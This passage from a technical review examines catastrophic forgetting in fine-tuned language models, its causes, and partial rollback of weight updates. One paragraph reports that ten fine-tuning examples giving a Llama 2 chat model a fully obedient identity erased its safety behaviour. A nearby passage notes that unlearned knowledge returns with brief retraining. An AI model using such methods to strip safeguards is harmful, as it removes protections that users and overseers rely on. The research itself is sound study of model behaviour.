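| L2KD | 40.7 | 95.6 | 98.5 |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6 | 94.1 | 96.0 |
| PCLL | 41.6 | 94.5 | 96.6 |

The last three methods generate replay examples of earlier tasks and use distillation. Their features remained good enough for a retrained head to do almost as well as a jointly trained model. Plain sequential fine-tuning left a larger gap, though the gap was close to zero on one set of questions about relations between people, places or organisations, and about 44 points on another.

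Before testing the model on each task, Kim and colleagues retrained its head on that task's training data, and they restored the old head after the test. Because every test used a specially prepared head, these scores don't measure how well a sequentially trained model would do in actual use.

A high score after retraining also doesn't always show that the model remembered the task. For one of the models trained with L2KD, the reported gains imply that a retrained head could already reach about 93% on relation questions *before* the rest of the network had trained on them. On a set of 150 kinds of user request, the corresponding figure was only about 5%, and it rose to 96% by the end of the sequence. The second result is much better evidence that the network had kept something from its earlier training. (Whether lost abilities are erased or only out of reach needs other tests too.)

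A more practical version retrains one head for all the tasks, using roughly one stored example per category. In four tests on Llama-3.2-1B, it raised average accuracy from 35.9% to 59.7% and improved backward transfer from −69.7 to −17.1. Retraining just the last layer therefore removed most of the measured forgetting, although accuracy remained far below that of joint training.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large assistants. Most of the models had about a billion weights or fewer, and none had more than 8 billion. The models also had to choose a short label from a growing list, which tends to bias the head towards recent labels. A model that writes long answers to varied questions may forget in other ways.

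### Equal learning, unequal forgetting

The choice of which weights to train can greatly affect how much a model forgets, even when it learns the new task equally well. Each layer of a transformer, the usual kind of language model, has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. Its *query and key* weights determine which tokens to draw from, and its *value and output* weights determine what information to move. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately.

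Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, tested these parts in an artificial setting. They trained a model with 25 million weights to memorise random sequences of 64 tokens and to perform breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting the nearest points first. They then taught it depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before turning back, while updating only one part of the network.

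Random sequences contain no pattern that would help the model guess, so its memory can be measured in bits. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes it worth 11 bits, and the model has to predict 63 of the 64 tokens. The total memory is

$$\sum_x \max\left\{0,\; 63 \times 11 + \sum_{t=2}^{64}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right\},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A perfectly remembered sequence counts for 693 bits, and one the model can only guess at counts for none.

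| Part updated | Accuracy on the new search (%) | Old memory kept (%) | Old memory kept with 1% replay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | about 91 | 54 | 80 |
| Value and output | about 91 | 19 | 76 |
| Feed-forward | 90.5 | 28 | 56 |

The model learned the new search equally well whether training changed the query–key or the value–output weights, and there were 4.2 million of each, so neither the amount learned nor the number of weights trained can explain the difference in forgetting. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model whose memory was only half full, so a shortage of space doesn't explain it either.

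Training in the other direction produced a clearer exception to the idea that learning more means forgetting more, because the weights that learned the most also did the least damage. When the model memorised new random sequences, the feed-forward weights stored 2.80 bits per trained weight, compared with 2.30 for the value–output weights and 1.54 for the query–key weights. In all three cases, the model could no longer complete a whole breadth-first search. But when Peng and colleagues gave it the correct steps so far, it still predicted 49% of the next tokens correctly after feed-forward training, 23% after query–key training and almost none after value–output training.

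Researchers reset one part of a trained model at a time to random values, then retrained the whole model and tracked how quickly its search skill returned. The skill returned fastest after they reset the feed-forward weights and slowest after they reset the whole attention block, which suggests that searching depends mostly on attention.

To test memory, the researchers reset part of the model, retrained it on only 10% of the sequences, and tested it on the other 90%. The model couldn't relearn sequences it wasn't retrained on, so any memory of them that returned must have survived in the parts that weren't reset. With the smallest set of sequences, 42% of the memory returned after resetting the query–key weights, 35% after resetting the value–output weights, and none after resetting the feed-forward weights. With the largest set, less than 2% returned after resetting either the query–key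 or the value–output weights.

Peng and colleagues infer that the feed-forward weights mainly store the sequences, while attention helps the model retrieve them. Training the value–output weights could then prevent the model from retrieving a sequence even though it is stored elsewhere. The replay result supports this explanation. When the value–output weights were trained, mixing in 1% of the old sequences raised retention from 19% to 76%, a much larger improvement than when the feed-forward weights were trained.

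The results for a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, were broadly similar. After training on predicting the output of computer programs, the query–key version scored 29.4% on the new task and kept 67.2% of the factual answers the base model had known. The value–output version scored 29.2% but kept 33.0%. The version that updated the feed-forward weights scored 21.1% and kept 6.8%.

The best part of the network to train depends on the task. When the aim was to learn new facts, the model learned only 1.0% of them with query–key training, compared with 92.2% with feed-forward training. Peng and colleagues used the same learning rate for every part, so tuning the rate for each part separately might narrow some of the gaps in forgetting. Still, differences this large are a reason to test selective rollback, which could undo changes in some parts of a network and keep them in others.

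### Better learners can still finish ahead on old tasks

Different base models can also have different trade-offs. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* examined a pre-training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta' - \gamma\lambda\theta,$$

where $\theta'$ is the weight after the ordinary training update, $\theta$ is its value before that update, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. Developers commonly set $\lambda$ to 0.1. In models of up to 4 billion weights, stronger decay during pre-training led to better results after fine-tuning. The best values tested were 1.0 for models that had trained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for one that had trained on 140. The advantage remained across 216 fine-tuning runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay.

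The paper measured learning on six reasoning tasks and retention on five older benchmarks of language understanding and common sense. The models that learned the new tasks best tended to end with higher scores on the older benchmarks, even though some of them had dropped further. For example, a model that falls from 50% to 46% has lost more than one that falls from 45% to 43%, but it still scores higher.

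If one model drops further than another and still finishes higher, it must have started higher. Part of this result may therefore come from comparing generally better models with generally worse ones, especially since some of the pre-training runs used extreme settings that harmed the model. The relationship is also based on few models, at most 10 in each group.

Strong weight decay could also hurt performance before fine-tuning began. In the model trained longest, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the average score on the older benchmarks from 61% to 60%, and raising $\lambda$ to 1.0 lowered the score to 56%. A developer who measured only the losses during fine-tuning would miss this earlier drop.

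### When limited capacity forces a trade-off

A model with a finite number of weights can store only a finite amount of information, so at some point learning something new must displace something old. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) expresses this limit as

$$I(\theta; D_{\text{new}}) + I(\theta; D_{\text{old}}) < C,$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that the weights hold about a dataset and $C$ is their total capacity. The paper concludes that methods which only protect old weights face an unavoidable trade-off.

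The inequality only limits the total information a model stores about the old and new data, so a model well below that limit can learn more about the new data without losing anything about the old. The inequality also requires the two datasets to be independent. If they share patterns, such as grammar or the rules of arithmetic, the same stored information can apply to both, and adding the two amounts counts it twice.

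Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested what happens near the limit by training a model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight. At that ratio, the model couldn't do well on English and Spanish at the same time, even when it trained on a mixture of both. This is strong evidence of a capacity limit, because joint training avoids learning the languages in sequence.

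Marek and colleagues then took two models trained on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on English-like text. The model trained on only 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Among models that started with the same English loss, the larger ones forgot less.

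Running out of capacity could become a practical problem for small models, since developers now train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. But it seems unlikely to explain most of the large losses seen in fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, which gives a model with 8 billion weights room for at least 16 billion bits. If fine-tuning adds a million tokens of new text and each takes 3 bits to store, the new text needs 3 million bits, or less than 0.02% of the total. Even a full model would have to displace only about that much. Yet one model lost nearly all of its ability at grade-school maths after training on medical questions, which is far out of proportion unless those few bits happened to be crucial.

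The replay experiment by Peng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their model's memory was full, but when the value–output weights were updated, including 1% of the old sequences in training let it keep about four times as much, with similar performance on the new search. Making room for the new skill therefore did not require most of the loss in the original run.

The training method is a more likely cause in such cases. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect old abilities, so it can produce a solution that damages them even when a less harmful one exists. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning when they trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematics. Adding a penalty for changed predictions on old data greatly reduced forgetting. The penalty also worked well when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to write code for designing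 computer chips, though most of their other models were far smaller and learned only one new task.

The learning rate affects which solution the model finds. Marek and colleagues trained small models until they all reached the same loss on Spanish, so each had learned about the same amount by that measure. Those with lower learning rates forgot less English but needed more training steps. Once the rate was low, halving it roughly doubled the number of steps and did little more to reduce forgetting. With replay, models trained at a high learning rate still forgot little, so the extra forgetting in the fast runs came from how they trained, not from how much Spanish they learned.

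## Is the lost ability erased or only out of reach?

When a model fails a test it used to pass, the ability may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there but go unused. In controlled experiments with invented facts, most of the knowledge that seemed lost was still in the weights, although longer training slowly erased some of it. For large models fine-tuned in ordinary ways, the evidence is thinner and more mixed. A successful rollback can't show which happened, because it brings back information from a saved checkpoint.

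### What each explanation predicts

If fine-tuning erased an ability, the model should need about as much training to regain it as a similar model that never had it. A small repair shouldn't bring it back unless the repair supplies the missing information, and rewording the question shouldn't help. If the ability is only out of reach, a little training should restore it, including parts that the training examples don't cover. A small correction to the weights or outputs might also work, as might a prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data. Both can happen in one model, since fine-tuning could erase some facts and put others out of reach.

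Some of the early evidence that lost abilities are only out of reach came from prompting. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, credit them with showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities.

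In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers with known skills, such as counting how often one letter appears in a string. They fine-tuned these models to count a different letter. In some runs the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a model could reuse its old count and add a constant. Fine-tuning usually left the old skill in place and added a thin "wrapper" of this kind. Removing a few weights or neurons often brought the old behaviour back, and retraining revived it in far fewer steps than training from scratch.

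### Facts that return without being retaught

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same people. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

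They then took checkpoints from every stage, trained each one briefly on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end of the new training. Without this retraining, the final model answered only about 11% of the old questions correctly. One person's birthday gives no clue to anyone else's, so a model that had lost the facts in the second half should have scored close to zero on them.

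Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of *task alignment*, the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. In the first 150 steps, the weights moved in much the same directions as when the model first learned to answer questions, which suggests that these steps were undoing that earlier training. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the lowest layers.

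Freezing the seven lowest layers and the input embeddings, and stopping once the model had learned the new questions, raised final accuracy on the old ones from 11% to 44%. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Both runs still scored above 99% on the new questions. But freezing too much can hinder learning. When the researchers edited facts in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, while freezing six from the start lowered it to 51%.

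They also found that fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and that fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived, because ten refusals might also teach a model with no safety training to refuse.

### A shared shift and a slower loss

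Palit and colleagues found that lost facts could return even without retraining on old data. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, and split the possible answers for each attribute between the groups. For example, group A's hometowns came from one half of a list of cities, and group B's came from the other half. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from group B's half.

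Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. In a version of the model with feed-forward blocks, recall fell to 53% after 30 steps, rose to 93%, and later dropped to 75%. Group A never appeared in the new training data, so the information behind the recovery must have stayed in the weights.

At its lowest point, the version without feed-forward blocks recalled 12% of group A's facts. But when the researchers compared only the answers from group A's half of the list, the model still ranked the right one first for 86% of the facts. Each half had roughly 60 to 110 options, so guessing would have got 1% or 2% right.

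The new answers all came from group B's half, so training pushed the model towards that half. Questions about the same attribute use similar wording, so the push also affected the old questions. Palit and colleagues separated this shared effect from the changes to individual facts. Let $s_a$ be how much the new training has changed the model's output scores for one old fact, $a$. They split this change into two parts:

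$$s_a = \bar{s} + d_a.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average change across everyone in group A for the given attribute, and $d_a$ is the remainder for that one fact. Subtracting $\bar{s}$ removed the collapse completely and left only the slow decline. This is strong evidence that the facts had survived, because one average for 2,000 people can't contain each person's answer.

The shift reversed because of *normalization*, which rescales the model's internal features to a fixed size. As the shared part of the features grew, the parts specific to each fact shrank. This helped at first, when the model's guesses about the new people were confidently wrong. Once the model had learned their individual answers, the shared part interfered with them, and training reduced it. Nothing similar corrected the changes to individual old facts, which kept building up.

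When the new answers came from both halves of the list, recall declined slowly instead of collapsing suddenly. A sudden drop may therefore be easier to reverse than a slow one, at least in models like these.

### Recovery while learning something else

Something similar can happen in larger models. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained the image-and-text model LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks in a row. After each task, they tested it on eight benchmarks not used in training. These are the scores when they updated the full model.

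| After training on | Average of eight benchmarks | Charts | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 76.4 | 80.1 | 87.1 |
| Bird species | 76.5 | 80.3 | 87.4 |
| Counting | 62.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Medical images | 73.9 | 77.9 | 83.1 |
| Text in images | 74.1 | 77.6 | 82.9 |
| Clocks | 65.5 | 66.9 | 68.6 |

The model's chart score rose by 14 points after training on questions about medical images, which are unlikely to teach it much about reading charts. Most of the chart-reading ability it seemed to lose during the counting stage was therefore probably still there. The recovery was incomplete, though, and the clock stage came last, so it is unknown whether the loss during that stage was also reversible.

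Zhu and colleagues suspected that training on counting had made the model tend to answer with numbers. They found that the model became more likely to use a number when describing ordinary pictures as its benchmark scores fell, with a rank correlation of 0.84. One version described a picture as "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." It could still recognise the boots and their colours, but it had turned the description into a count.

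*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that language models trained on worked maths problems gradually became less likely to answer multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D and more likely to begin a worked solution. Leaving out the most extreme training signals protected other general abilities but hardly affected this drift in answer format. Using one format for the maths training and another for the multiple-choice questions largely preserved the old behaviour, and the model still learned the maths.

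### What a fixed correction fails to repair

If most forgetting were a general preference for certain words, one fixed adjustment to the model's output scores should undo it. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested this on 14 pairs of models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Each pair consisted of an earlier model and one derived from it by further training, and Yang measured how well both predicted ordinary web text. The correction changed the probability of token $v$ in context $x$ to

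$$p(v \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{z_v(x)}{T} + b_v\right),$$

where $z_v(x)$ is the token's original score, $b_v$ is a fixed bonus or penalty, and the *temperature* $T$ makes all the predictions more or less confident.

A correction like this can also improve the earlier model, so Yang fitted one to each model and measured how much the gap between them shrank. Suppose the prediction errors are 2.6 for the earlier model and 3.0 for the derived one, and the corrections reduce them to 2.5 and 2.8. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, so the correction recovers 25% of the loss.

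The bonuses and penalties alone recovered less than 10% in every pair. Adding a temperature raised the best recovery to 36%, for an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model. The two models further trained on mathematics lost the most and recovered only about 1%.

A partial recovery doesn't show that the lost information is intact. Yang simulated damage by adding random noise to a small model's output weights, with no planted bias or change in temperature, and the combined correction still recovered 29% of the loss. (This figure isn't a threshold for the real models, because the simulation used a tiny vocabulary and fitted a bonus for every token, while the corrections for the real models covered only the 4,096 most common tokens.) Part of the gain may come from making a damaged model less confident when it is wrong.

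These results are strong evidence against the idea that forgetting is mostly a fixed change in word preferences, but they don't rule out a loss of access that depends on the context. The shift that Palit and colleagues removed differed for each attribute, so a single correction for all text could easily miss it. Yang's test also measured only the prediction of web text, and a model could do badly on that and still have kept its factual knowledge.

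### When does fast relearning show survival?

Relearning tests have the opposite weakness, because the training can teach the lost ability again. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, the robot model Pi0 regained its best performance on a forgotten task in 6% to 11% of the steps it originally needed. A small model without pre-training needed 33% to 187%. Both models relearned from the task's full original data, so the evidence that the ability survived is the speed of relearning, not the recovery itself.

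The baseline was the time the same model took to learn the task the first time. By the second time, it had also trained on the next task in the same benchmark, which could have made it learn faster even if nothing of the old skill remained. A better control would be a model trained on the same sequence without the forgotten task. The small model's slow relearning makes the extra training a less likely explanation, but that model also differs from Pi0 in size and pre-training.

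The same question arises in research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge from a model on purpose. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced a language model's score on the targeted material from 78.9 to 0, and further training brought it back to 78.2. Other attempts at recovery, such as storing the weights at lower precision, restored nothing. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery depended more on whether the new training sentences had a similar structure to the removed ones than on whether they covered the same topic.

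*UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a control model retrained without the data they were supposed to forget. All the models received the same short relearning session with 20 examples. On faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the control, which suggests that some of the removed information had survived. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less than the control. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that an ability is gone, because the unlearning may have made it harder to learn again.

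Zheng and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing facts they had left out of the retraining. That works well for unrelated facts but is harder for a general skill like programming, where practice on one problem also helps with others.

### Survival in the weights or restoration from a checkpoint

A rollback has a more basic problem as a test of survival. Imagine that fine-tuning had replaced every weight with a random number, leaving no trace of the base model. If $r$ is the set of random weights, a uniform rollback gives

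$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha r.$$

With a small enough α, the old abilities would return because the weights would be almost the same as the base model's. All the recovered information would come from the saved copy of the base model. The same applies to Abro and Tahir's rollback method, which needs no training data but does need the base checkpoint.

Some rollbacks undo so little of the fine-tuning update that the lost ability probably survived in the weights. Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on invented people until its recall of facts it had known before fell from 87% to 28%. They then removed the strongest single direction from each weight matrix's update. This direction made up about 15% of a typical update by squared size. Recall rose to 77%, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. In another run, on real products and their makers,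 recall of the old facts never recovered during training, but the same edit raised it from 55% to 79%. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts from 100% to 66%, so the removed directions held some of the new learning too.

Knowledge can also survive when a simple rollback fails to recover it. Zheng and colleagues subtracted part of the weight change made during the earlier epochs of the new training. This raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to only 23%, while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99%. Yet their retraining test had shown that the model still had nearly all the old facts.

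A rollback would be better evidence that an ability survived if the saved checkpoint never had it. Suppose a model learns task 1 and then seems to forget it while learning task 2. Moving its weights back towards the original base model can't copy in a skill the base model lacked. If its task 1 score then rose well above the base model's, the fine-tuned weights must have supplied at least part of the skill.

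## Why might undoing part of an update restore old abilities?

Undoing nearly the whole update is bound to restore old abilities, but a rollback is useful only if they return faster than the new ability fades. The usual reason to expect this is the shape of the two losses. Fine-tuning ends near the bottom of the new task's loss, where a small step in any direction raises that loss only slightly. The same weights are on a slope of the old task's loss, so a small step back lowers that loss by much more.

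### Two losses along one line

Consider only the models on the straight line between the base weights and the fine-tuned weights, θ(α) = θ0 + αΔ. Suppose the base weights minimise the old loss and the fine-tuned weights minimise the new one. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum and looks like a parabola nearby. If both losses are exact parabolas along the whole line, then

$$L_{\text{old}}(\alpha) = L_{\text{old}}(0) + a\,\alpha^2, \qquad L_{\text{new}}(\alpha) = L_{\text{new}}(1) + b\,(1-\alpha)^2.$$

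Here $a$ is the damage the full update does to the old task, and $b$ is the model's total gain on the new one. For any $a$ and $b$, keeping half of the update leaves a quarter of the damage, because ½ squared is ¼, and gives up a quarter of the gain. With $a$ = 0.40 and $b$ = 0.80, the losses are as follows.

| Retained share (α) | Rise in old loss | Shortfall on new task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
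| 1 (no rollback) | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.324 | 0.008 | 0.332 |
| 2/3 | 0.178 | 0.089 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| 0 (base model) | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Undoing the first tenth of the update removes 19% of the damage to the old task and 1% of the gain on the new one. The trade-off gets worse as more of the update is undone. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.25 recovers another 0.075 on the old task but loses 0.25 on the new one.

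Setting the slope of the total to zero gives the best retained share,

$$\alpha^* = \frac{b}{a+b},$$

which is 2/3 here, with a total of 0.267 against 0.400 for no rollback. This counts both losses equally. A developer who cared twice as much about the old task would choose α = 0.5. Since α* is below 1 whenever $a$ is above zero, the argument recommends some rollback for every model that has forgotten anything at all. That is a suspiciously general conclusion, and it depends entirely on the premises.

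The size of $a$ depends on how far the weights moved and how sharply the old loss curves in that direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write it as

$$a \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix that describes the old loss's curvature around the base weights. They pre-trained 60-million-weight models with a method that favours flatter regions of the loss, then fine-tuned them on code. The old loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinarily trained models that had learned the code equally well. So curvature does seem to matter for how much a model forgets.

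Some evidence also supports the shape of the curves. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on maths and medicine with LoRA and similar methods, then tested models along the line. As α rose from zero, the new-task score typically improved first and general ability dropped sharply later, much as the parabolas predict. In checkpoints saved during training, by contrast, general ability fell first and the new skill arrived later. A rollback therefore doesn't retrace the path of training, and stopping training early may not have the same effect.

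The argument has four premises:

- The base weights minimise the old loss.
- The fine-tuned weights minimise the new loss.
- Both losses follow parabolas along the line between them.
- Ability improves smoothly as loss falls.

### Which weights does each task depend on?

The curves above say nothing about whether the two tasks really conflict. Take a model with two weights, where the old task depends only on the first and the new task only on the second:

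$$\text{rise in old loss} = 0.40\,(w_1 - 1)^2, \qquad \text{shortfall on new task} = 0.80\,(w_2 - 1)^2.$$

The base model is at (1, 0), so it does the old task perfectly. Fine-tuning moves the second weight from 0 to 1, as the new task requires. Suppose the first weight also drifts from 1 to 0 because of weight decay, which shrinks weights whether or not the new task uses them. The fine-tuned model is then at (0, 1).

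A uniform rollback to α = 2/3 gives (1/3, 2/3) and the same total as before, 0.267. A selective rollback that restores only the first weight gives (1, 1), where both tasks are perfect, so the uniform rollback reduced performance on the new task unnecessarily.

Now suppose both tasks depend on one weight, and the old task works best at 0 and the new one at 1:

$$\text{rise in old loss} = 0.40\,w^2, \qquad \text{shortfall on new task} = 0.80\,(w-1)^2.$$

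No rollback can satisfy both tasks, and neither can any other training method. The lowest possible total is 0.267, at $w$ = 2/3.

A uniform rollback produces the same table of scores in both examples, although there is no real trade-off in the first and a complete one in the second. Testing many values of α therefore can't show whether stability and plasticity truly conflict in a model, because it covers only the line between the original and fine-tuned weights.

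Real networks fall somewhere in between, and their weights also interact. If fine-tuning changes two layers so that they work together, restoring one of them can break the new skill without bringing back the old one.

### When an end of the line isn't a minimum

If the base weights don't minimise the old loss, that loss already has a slope at α = 0. It then contains a first-order term, one proportional to α itself:

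$$L_{\text{old}}(\alpha) = L_{\text{old}}(0) + g\,\alpha + c\,\alpha^2.$$

In the extreme case, $g$ = 0.40 and $c$ = 0, so the full damage is still 0.40 but grows in a straight line. Keeping half of the update now undoes only half of the damage, instead of three quarters, and still loses a quarter of the gain. The best total is 0.35, at α = 0.75, a much smaller improvement on 0.40. If the new loss were a straight line too, undoing any fraction of the damage would lose the same fraction of the gain, and a partial rollback would have no advantage over choosing one of the two models.

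Watts and colleagues expect the slope to be small because developers pre-train models for so long. That is reasonable for the average loss over all the pre-training data, but an "old ability" is usually narrower, such as grade-school maths. A base model can have a low average loss and still have plenty of room to improve at maths, so the slope for that ability may be far from zero.

It can also be negative, which helps. With $g$ = −0.20 and $c$ = 0.60, the full update still does 0.40 of damage, but half of it does only 0.05, and a sixth of it leaves the model slightly *better* at the old task than the base model was. (A small sample of old data is enough to estimate this slope.)

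Sequential fine-tuning makes the premise harder to satisfy. A checkpoint saved after task 2 should be near a minimum for task 2, but there is no reason for it to be near one for task 1.

The fine-tuned weights, at α = 1, may not minimize the new loss along the line. If training stopped while the new loss was still falling quickly, even the first steps back raise it noticeably, because they undo learning that was still going on. If training went on too long, the new loss on held-out examples may be lowest somewhere before α = 1. A small rollback would then improve performance on both tasks, though a developer could get part of the same benefit by training better in the first place.

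### Could the models in between be worse than both ends?

A parabolic loss can't have a hump in the middle of the line, but a neural network's loss easily can. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn has the output $w_1 w_2 x$. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give identical outputs, but at their midpoint, (0, 0), the output is always zero. Restoring only one of the weights is even worse, because it reverses the sign of every output.

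Researchers call such a hump a *loss barrier*, and they call two models *linearly mode connected* if there is almost no barrier on the straight line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the barrier as the highest error along the line minus the average error at its ends:

$$B = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E(\alpha) - \frac{E(0)+E(1)}{2}.$$

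In one study, researchers trained two copies of each of several image networks on the same data, using a different random order for each copy. When the copies separated at the very start of training, models with weights partway between theirs did no better than random guessing, except in the smallest network. When the copies separated later, these in-between models performed about as well as the copies themselves. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for one small network, while the larger ResNet-50 needed 20%.

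Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights separate only after pre-training ends. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020), pairs of such image models had no barrier between them, and some models on the line between them were slightly better than either one. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both models started from the same random weights. On photographs, these pairs also ended up about four times as far apart as the pre-trained pairs.

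These experiments are the main source of the no-barrier premise, but they don't test it directly. They compared two models trained for the same task, while a rollback connects a base model to a version of itself trained for something else. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that a straight path without a barrier is more plausible for fine-tuned language models because they share a long training history and differ only by the last update, but it warns that this guarantees nothing for an arbitrary checkpoint. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adds that combining two models depends on whether they use the same internal mechanisms, so a low barrier may not be enough.

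When the two ends have different losses, $B$ can be positive even if the loss has no hump between them. In the running example, the old loss rises steadily from 0 to 0.40, but $B$ is still 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. For a rollback, it is more useful to check whether any model in between is worse than *both* ends.

### How well do language models fit these premises?

In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) moved instruction-tuned models back towards their base versions and measured how well they predicted Wikipedia text. For four Qwen, Mistral and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss fell steadily all the way back to the base version and ended 0.04 to 0.09 lower. In the three larger models, instruction tuning had changed the weights in a typical layer by only 0.6% to 4.5% of their overall size.

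The results were very different where the weights had moved further. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average change was about 16%, and the loss rose by 2.7 on the way back. In two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with long further training on code or maths, the changes were about 36% and 47%, and the loss rose by 6.7 and 7.8. Wang concludes that long further training can take a model out of the region that a straight line can cross without a large rise in loss.

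The large rises in loss probably don't show what a full rollback would do, though. In Llama-3.2-1B, the loss peaked at 5.91 at the *base* end of the line, and a working base model should predict Wikipedia text far better than that. Wang interpolated the transformer layers, and the most likely explanation is that the token embeddings and the final parts of the network kept their fine-tuned values. The base end would then combine parts of two models that no longer work together, much like restoring one weight in the multiplication example.

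Selective rollback can raise the loss, depending on which layer is restored. Restoring only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B raised the loss by 2.76, while restoring any single layer from the third to the second-last made almost no difference.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) tested the effect of training for too long. The researchers trained LoRA versions of three small Qwen 3.5 models on five kinds of data, for up to five times as many steps as gave the best validation loss. The barrier between pairs of these specialised models grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35. The researchers suggest that LoRA's restricted updates keep the models in the same region. Long training still reduced the accuracy of a simple average of the five models by 14 to 23 points. It might harm a rollback of one model less, because a rollback doesn't mix in four unrelated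 updates.

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), an earlier study of image models and the language model T5, also found that longer training made merged models worse, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, the study attributes this to difficult examples that the models memorise late in training and lose when merged. If the same holds for rollback, the model may lose the rarest parts of the new task first.

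Watts and colleagues ran the closest test of high learning rates. They compared the actual rise in old loss after fine-tuning with the parabola predicted from the curvature at the base weights. The prediction was close at low learning rates but usually too large at high ones, where it also got worse with longer pre-training.

When the curvature overestimates forgetting, a partial rollback may remove a smaller share of the damage than predicted, even though the model forgot less than expected. Suppose the curvature predicts a rise of 0.80 and the real rise is 0.40. The old loss must then climb more slowly than the parabola somewhere along the line. If it follows the parabola as far as α = 0.5, it has risen by 0.20 at that point, so undoing half of the update removes half of the damage instead of the three quarters the parabola predicts. Watts and colleagues measured only the end of the line,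 so the real curve might flatten earlier or later than this.

### Small changes in loss, sudden changes in answers

Benchmarks usually count right answers, and an answer can change suddenly while the loss changes smoothly. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, track the *margin* of each fact, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. The model answers correctly when the margin is above zero.

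Suppose a base model answers a question about an old fact correctly with a margin of 1, and fine-tuning lowers the margin to −0.5. If the damage follows a parabola, the margin is 1 − 1.5α², where α is the fraction of the update kept, and the right answer returns once α drops below about 0.82. Suppose the margin for a new fact follows the mirror image of this curve, 1 − 1.5(1 − α)², so the model answers that question correctly until α drops below about 0.18. Between 0.18 and 0.82, the model gets both questions right, so rolling back to this range does not lower accuracy, although both losses are above their minimum.

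If each full change in margin is 10 instead of 1.5, the old answer returns only below α = 0.32, and the new one disappears below 0.68. At α = 0.5 the model gets both wrong, so accuracy is lower there than at either end, even without a barrier in either margin. A benchmark score will change gradually if the questions' thresholds are widely spread and abruptly if they are clustered.

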